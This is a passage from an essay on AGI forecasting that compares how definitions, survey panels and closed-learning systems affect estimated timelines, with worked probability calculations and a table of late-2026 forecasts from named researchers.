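In a newer survey, a forecasting panel called LEAP defined AGI more precisely, as AI that outperforms top-10-per-cent experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work for at most five times what a human costs. The panel's median forecast was 2050. LEAP published the results in June, and Lee (2026) describes them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether anyone can score forecasts of AGI.

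Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Half of the group described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and nine-tenths expected it by 2040. Epoch AI characterises them roughly as junior AI professionals who worry about the consequences, so they are not typical of AI researchers. But LEAP's panel includes superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events and a poor record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The LEAP panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of that year's breakthroughs in mathematics, which is another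 reason to give its forecast of 2050 less weight.

Under a sufficiently demanding definition of AGI, closed learning scarcely affects the forecast. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and multiplied their probabilities to get 0.4 per cent. One, to which they gave a 40 per cent chance, was that somebody would find a way for AI to learn faster than people do. They thought this would require new kinds of simulation or parallel training.

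If a closed learner with skills that transfer made that step certain, the product would rise from 0.4 to 1 per cent. If it also supplied the missing algorithms, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 60 per cent, the product would be about 1.7 per cent. The rest of their pessimism comes from the cost of computing, the difficulty of making good robots and chips, and the risk of wars and other interruptions. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, and say they looked for routes that avoid some of the steps. Even if the figure is wrong, the structure of the estimate is useful. It shows that the more an AGI has to do in the physical world, the less a breakthrough in learning alone would raise the chance of getting one.

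### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate how much the definition matters, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI by some other route within a certain period, for example from models trained on human text, and an independent 30 per cent chance that somebody builds a closed learner that is superhuman at everything in its own environment.

Suppose AGI could arrive by two independent routes. One produces an AI that learns only from its own data in a closed environment, and has a 30 per cent chance of success. The other has a 50 per cent chance. If the closed learner counts as AGI, the chance that both routes fail is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent, so the chance of AGI is 65 per cent. If it counts only when its skills transfer to real work, and the chance of that is 40 per cent, the closed route succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. The chance that both routes fail is then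 0.5 × 0.88, or 44 per cent, so the chance of AGI is 56 per cent. Two people who agree about every future event could therefore give forecasts nine points apart because they define AGI differently.

The size of the gap depends on the other route:

| Chance of AGI by another route | Total if the closed learner counts | Total if it counts only when it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 21% |
| 50% | 65% | 56% |
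| 90% | 93% | 91% |

Someone who is almost sure that language models will lead to AGI can ignore the question of closed learners when forecasting a date. For someone who thinks language models won't lead to AGI, as Silver more or less does, counting closed learners as generally intelligent nearly doubles the total probability of AGI.

The two routes are unlikely to be independent, because faster chips and better reinforcement learning would help both. In the extreme case, a closed learner would succeed only in futures where the other route succeeded too, and the total probability of AGI would stay at 50 per cent under either definition. Practice on self-generated programs could also reduce the amount of human text that a language model needs, which would raise the other route's probability above 50 per cent even if no closed learner ever qualified as AGI.

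### Forecasts in late 2026

The recent forecasts in the next table seem to contradict each other unless they are read with the middle column. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports the estimates of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, explained a recent change of mind in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave his longer estimate in a conversation that Patel published two weeks later as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The dates from Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind come from The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* and Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

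| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI that can take over AI research | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg (November) | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically do | provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis (October) | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years |
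| Patel (November) | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil (November) | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil (November) | full automation | median 2040 |

*State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI, so the prediction can't be scored fairly. Its publishers do score their own predictions, and they judged two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong.

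Legg is forecasting the least demanding kind of AGI in the table. In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind. Full AGI would be capable of rare achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis is forecasting AGI that meets this higher standard, so he is more optimistic than Legg, although their dates look similar.

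Hassabis has also proposed testing this by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This would in effect test closed learning in a system that starts with human knowledge and gets nothing more. The necessary facts were already on record. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and physicists had measured very precisely that different materials fall at the same rate. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the previous century. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't rule out success, which would show that reasoning from old data can produce a profound new theory.

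A closed learner that started with no human data couldn't take the test. It might invent the same geometry, because that is part of mathematics, but it wouldn't know about Mercury. If its simulated world followed Newton's laws exactly, all its evidence would support them.

The test would be difficult to run properly, since there is much less text from before 1911 than developers train on today, and a single later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer. A pass would be very strong evidence of generality. Almost every person would fail, however, so a failure would be only weak evidence that a system had not reached Legg's minimal AGI.

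A learner that had just left a closed environment would not meet any of the other definitions in the table either. It would come closest to meeting the one based on AI research, which happens largely on computers, but it would still have to understand code and instructions written by people.

### AI research as a closed environment

The earliest dates in the table depend heavily on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Closed learning is more directly relevant to this than the definitions suggest. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, lists recursive self-improvement among four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein notes that it can work through data as well as code and chips, and gives AlphaZero as his example.

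Erdil's main disagreement with the optimists also concerns something like a closed system. He imagines a fixed amount of computing power and, apart from synthetic data, a roughly fixed amount of data. Better AIs use those resources more efficiently to find further improvements, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress has happened in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50 per cent.

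Patel's case for an early date starts from mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving famous problems in about two years. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking deep new questions or founding new fields, but he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new way of training gives a better model, which it can test by experiment. The persistence and skill at combining known ideas that helped AI succeed in mathematics may therefore be enough for AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, likewise expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already done with mathematics.

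Some evidence suggests that the loop has begun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that the estimate relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. It also gives the economists' main objection, that each further step in AI has cost more than the last, so a faster researcher may only reach the expensive steps sooner.

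Kapoor and colleagues object to the comparison with mathematics. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models, which will make experiments much easier, but doubts that this will make the models very different in nature.

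Patel could answer that a company needs training methods that work, not papers that please reviewers. This is partly right, but reviewers also judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and a company that misjudges this will spend a lot of money on a method that doesn't work.

Schaul's condition of good feedback helps locate the disagreement. Checking whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting unseen text is nearly as easy as checking who won a game of chess, so a closed loop could greatly improve the model's predictions. It is much harder to check from inside the loop whether the model gives better advice to a worried patient. An AI company could therefore see extremely fast progress on its internal measures and slower progress on the work that most definitions of AGI refer to.

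The loop might still lead to general intelligence indirectly, by discovering better ways to learn. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses, including the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over the research. If he is right, the resulting systems would be general in Chollet's sense and could learn contingent facts soon after encountering them. These forecasts thus assume something close to Silver's thesis that a system can discover how to learn efficiently mostly by computing. Unlike his thesis, they start from models full of human knowledge, which makes the assumption considerably easier to believe.

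### Which results should change a forecast

An impressive AI result can reveal little about how close AGI is. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of mathematics videos, Patel recalls having asked Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson predicted that winning gold would be one more benchmark. AI reached that level in 2025 but still could not do plenty of ordinary office work.

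How far a result should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it is if the forecast event is coming than if it isn't. In the illustrative calculation, the chance that a closed learner's skills transfer to real work was 40 per cent. Suppose a new system masters ten more board games, and that this had a 95 per cent chance of happening if transfer will work and a 90 per cent chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the 40 per cent becomes

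0.4 × 0.95 ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.41

so the result tells us almost nothing. Now suppose that a learner without human data leaves its simulation and learns several unfamiliar games, designed by outsiders, with about as much practice as a person needs. If this had a 50 per cent chance when transfer will work and only a 5 per cent chance when it won't, the 40 per cent rises to 87. With everything else unchanged, the total chance of AGI goes up from 56 to 63 per cent.

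After AlphaZero, stronger play in another game with known rules should do little to change forecasts of AGI, because people who doubted that game-playing would lead to AGI didn't expect AI to be bad at games. The same is true of a longer run in the same simulation, unless it makes the system quicker at learning something outside that simulation.

When self-play by a language model succeeds, as when Absolute Zero improves at mathematics or an OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem, the success should raise expectations for systems that combine human knowledge with reliable feedback. In the calculation, it affects the 50 per cent for other routes, so people are wrong to cite it as support for learning from nothing.

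Results like Cowsik and colleagues' could affect both numbers. If their tiny learner's progress at predicting natural data continued in models a thousand times larger, developers would probably need less human text. Genewein lists a shortage of good data as one obstacle to making today's models bigger. Forecasters who expect that shortage to delay AGI would then have a reason to predict an earlier date.

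A system that began with only the axioms in Lean and rediscovered much of university mathematics would also be significant, because it would have chosen worthwhile questions for itself over a long period. Absolute Zero and its successors have not done this without help. The system would still have learned nothing about the outside world, so it should change forecasts of automated mathematics much more than forecasts of LEAP's kind of AGI.

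Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games. If a language model does this after reading the players' guides, it will be further evidence for the usual route. But people who dismissed closed learning should change their minds if Silver's superlearner does it without guides and in the few dozen hours a person might take.

A failure is also evidence if the attempt was serious. Suppose Ineffable Intelligence spends several years and most of its money, and its superlearner excels in its own simulations but learns no faster than a beginner elsewhere. The chance of transfer might reasonably fall from 40 to 10 per cent. That would lower the total in the calculation only from 56 to about 52 per cent. Legg and Hassabis expect AGI from systems that have learned from people, so they would have little reason to change their dates.
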